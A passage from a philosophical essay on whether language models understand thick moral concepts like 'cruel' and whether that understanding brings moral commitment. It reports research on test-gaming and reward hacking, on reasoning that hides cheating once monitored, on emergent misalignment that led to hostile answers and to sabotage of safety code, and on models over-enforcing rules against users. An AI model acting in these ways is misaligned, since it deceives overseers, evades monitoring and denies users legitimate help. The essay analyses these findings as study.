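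- It may have had some disposition against cheating that a stronger disposition to score well overcame. A person who cheats in an exam and feels bad about it still treats the dishonesty as a reason.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, provides evidence that bears on the first doubt. They examined the reasoning that a model wrote down before it acted. The reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "Let's hack", followed by code that tricked the tests. So at least in these cases the description came before the act. When the researchers penalised the model for such remarks, it could learn to leave them out while still exploiting the tests.

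The third doubt is harder to remove. We would have to vary how much a model gains from cheating and see whether it ever gives up a small gain because cheating is dishonest. If it cheated whenever doing so improved its score even slightly, we would have no sign that dishonesty counted against cheating. METR's two sets of tasks don't settle this, because they also differed in how easy it was to cheat.

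Snoswell and his co-authors conclude more generally that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They find this unsurprising, because a language model isn't an integrated individual whose judgments we should expect to govern what it does. They also see the gap as an opportunity. Recognising good conduct is usually easier than producing it, so a model's own judgments could help train its behaviour.

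### Fine-tuning on insecure code

If understanding and commitment are distinct in a language model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Jan Betley and colleagues came close to doing this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no statements about ethics.

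The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user.

Models in two control conditions gave almost no such answers. One was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had asked for it for a class on computer security. The effect therefore depended partly on whether the assistant was deceiving the person it was supposed to help, since flawed code alone didn't produce it.

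Several groups followed this up:

- Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad medical advice and other harmful text, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters.
- Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona" and that largely controlled the effect. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse it.
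- Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. Once it had learnt to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. If the instructions during training said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.
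- Betley and colleagues published a version in *Nature* in January 2026, with hostile answers in as many as half of the trials for some models.

None of these papers draws conclusions about thick concepts, but two inferences are tempting. The first is that the models seem to group acts roughly as people with thick concepts do. Two of the model's misdeeds, hiding a flaw in someone's code and telling a bored person to do something dangerous, aren't much alike descriptively, but both are callous or malicious. In both the Betley and MacDiarmid experiments, the training had much less effect when the same code was no longer a betrayal or a cheat.

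This doesn't show that the resemblance is entirely evaluative, as Roberts or Dancy might claim. Novels and films are full of villains who betray their friends and long to rule the world. A model might have learnt which behaviours tend to occur together in stories, and that is a descriptive pattern. The toxic persona that Wang describes fits this explanation well.

The second inference is that training changed GPT-4o's commitments and left its understanding intact. Nobody in these experiments asked the model, before and after fine-tuning, to tell cruel remarks from merely tactless ones, so we lack a crucial test of this inference. If the model did equally well both times, it would have the same grasp of the distinction with and without the disposition to act on it. If it did worse, a follower of McDowell could say that the training had clouded its view of what matters. I expect only a small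 decline, because a model that reliably picks the harmful answer must have some way of telling which answer is harmful, as the skilful bully in section 12 does.

### Whether models mean anything by "cruel"

All of this assumes that a model's use of "cruel" has something to do with cruelty. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller denied this in 2020, arguing that nothing can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages that two stranded people send each other. It can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

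Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, defend the opposite view. They begin with a general theory on which one experience means another by picking it out, as a loud noise means danger to an animal. A concept is a whole set of such relations. The concept of fairness, for example, consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. Society as a whole has concepts of this kind, full of disagreements that reflect their long history. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

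1. Values such as fairness exist in the relations that a society has built up around them.
2. For many of these values, language is where people mainly work out what they are.
3. All the text in the world is therefore a very good model of society's values.
4. A language model comes close to capturing the relations in that text.
5. So even before any later training, it grasps morality "in concept".

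Pock and colleagues infer that the later training narrows the many moral outlooks already present in the model to those of the trainers, rather than giving values to an amoral machine. They admit that the picture of society is incomplete, since cultures that pass on their traditions orally hardly appear in the data.

They consider the objection that meaning requires intentions, which a model may lack. They answer that a speaker has to anticipate how a hearer will take her words, and that a model can do this without having one coherent point of view. They also consider the objection that we merely read meaning into a model's output. They reply that we also read meaning into what other people say, and that anyone who refuses to ends up a solipsist.

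This second reply is too quick. We have to interpret other people to understand them, but we have further reasons to think they mean something. When my neighbour says that a remark was cruel, she has usually winced at such remarks and been hurt by some of them. The question is how much of this experience a speaker needs in order to mean something by the word. Bender and Koller's example is persuasive for "stick", which people learn to apply by looking at and handling sticks, but less so for "cruel", since most of us call Nero cruel having only read about him. But we also know suffering from our own case, and a model that had only the text would be more like Michael Smith's blind woman with her colour-detecting machine.

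Even if Pock and colleagues are right about grasp, their conclusion counts against commitment to any one outlook, at least for a model that has only learnt to predict text. Such a model can't be committed to one of society's conflicting outlooks if it reflects all of them at once.

### Outsider, observer or holder of commitments

We can now compare three ways of describing a language model that uses "cruel" well.

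A language model might be *an outsider who succeeds*, sorting acts correctly with no representation of why anyone minds. That would refute McDowell's claim that outsiders must fail. It would also seem to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because the trained network would amount to a very complicated rule leading from descriptions to verdicts. But an insider's brain also gets from descriptions to verdicts somehow, and McDowell's argument was only about people who don't understand the insiders' concerns. Guarini's small network, which sorted a few hundred prepared cases, had no access to those concerns. A language model is trained on text in which millions of people explain them, so its success doesn't show that an outsider could do as well. To test this, researchers could remove every explanation of why cruelty matters from the training text, leave only the verdicts, and measure how much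 worse the resulting model did. This would be difficult, since people's concerns show in almost everything they write.

A language model might instead be *an observer*, who represents an outlook without holding it. This fits a model that has only learnt to predict text, since it can continue a puritan's sermon about lewdness and then a libertine's reply. But such a model may have no outlook of its own to return to, as Williams's observer does. Models that have had the later training are less even-handed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' advice on real dilemmas with people's judgments, and found that the advice matched those judgments where people agreed with one another. Where people were divided, the models relied on a narrower set of values and missed much of the disagreement. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially, so they could represent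 outlooks that they normally left out.

Or it might be *a holder of commitments that training can change*. The later training seems to produce general dispositions. A model that refuses to help one user mock a colleague will usually refuse another who puts the request differently, and the experiments on insecure code suggest that one change can affect conduct in many unrelated situations. But the dispositions don't always match the concept. Lazar reports that training models to obey rules has made them too eager to enforce rules, even absurd or unjust ones, on their users. A person really committed to fairness would treat a rule's injustice as a reason against enforcing it.

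A further problem is that models' dispositions can be unstable. Hardly anyone would turn hostile to humanity after writing 6,000 pieces of faulty code, or recover after a few hundred good deeds, as models have after similar training. But a disposition can still be a commitment even if training can alter it, since human commitments also depend on upbringing, and cults, wars and brain injuries can change them. How a model behaves between rounds of training matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Models now seem to pick out much the same moral features despite distractions, but o3 cheated on some tasks even though it rejected cheating when asked about it.

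The second and third descriptions can both be true of one system. On present evidence, predicting text most likely produces something like an observer of many outlooks, and later training adds dispositions that favour one of them, imperfectly and reversibly. If so, the system's understanding comes first and its commitment has a separate source, much as philosophers who believe in amoralists have always said about people.

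Defenders of the view that understanding brings commitment can't use it against Bostrom if they also insist that no language model fully grasps "cruel". Language models already write software and pass difficult examinations. If they do so without fully grasping thick concepts, then considerable intelligence doesn't require that grasp, and the second of the three claims at the start of this section is doubtful. If they do grasp the concepts, then o3 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o count against the first claim. Defenders could reply that much more intelligent systems will need the full grasp that present ones lack, but they would then have to name a prediction or planning task that an uncommitted observer is bound to fail.
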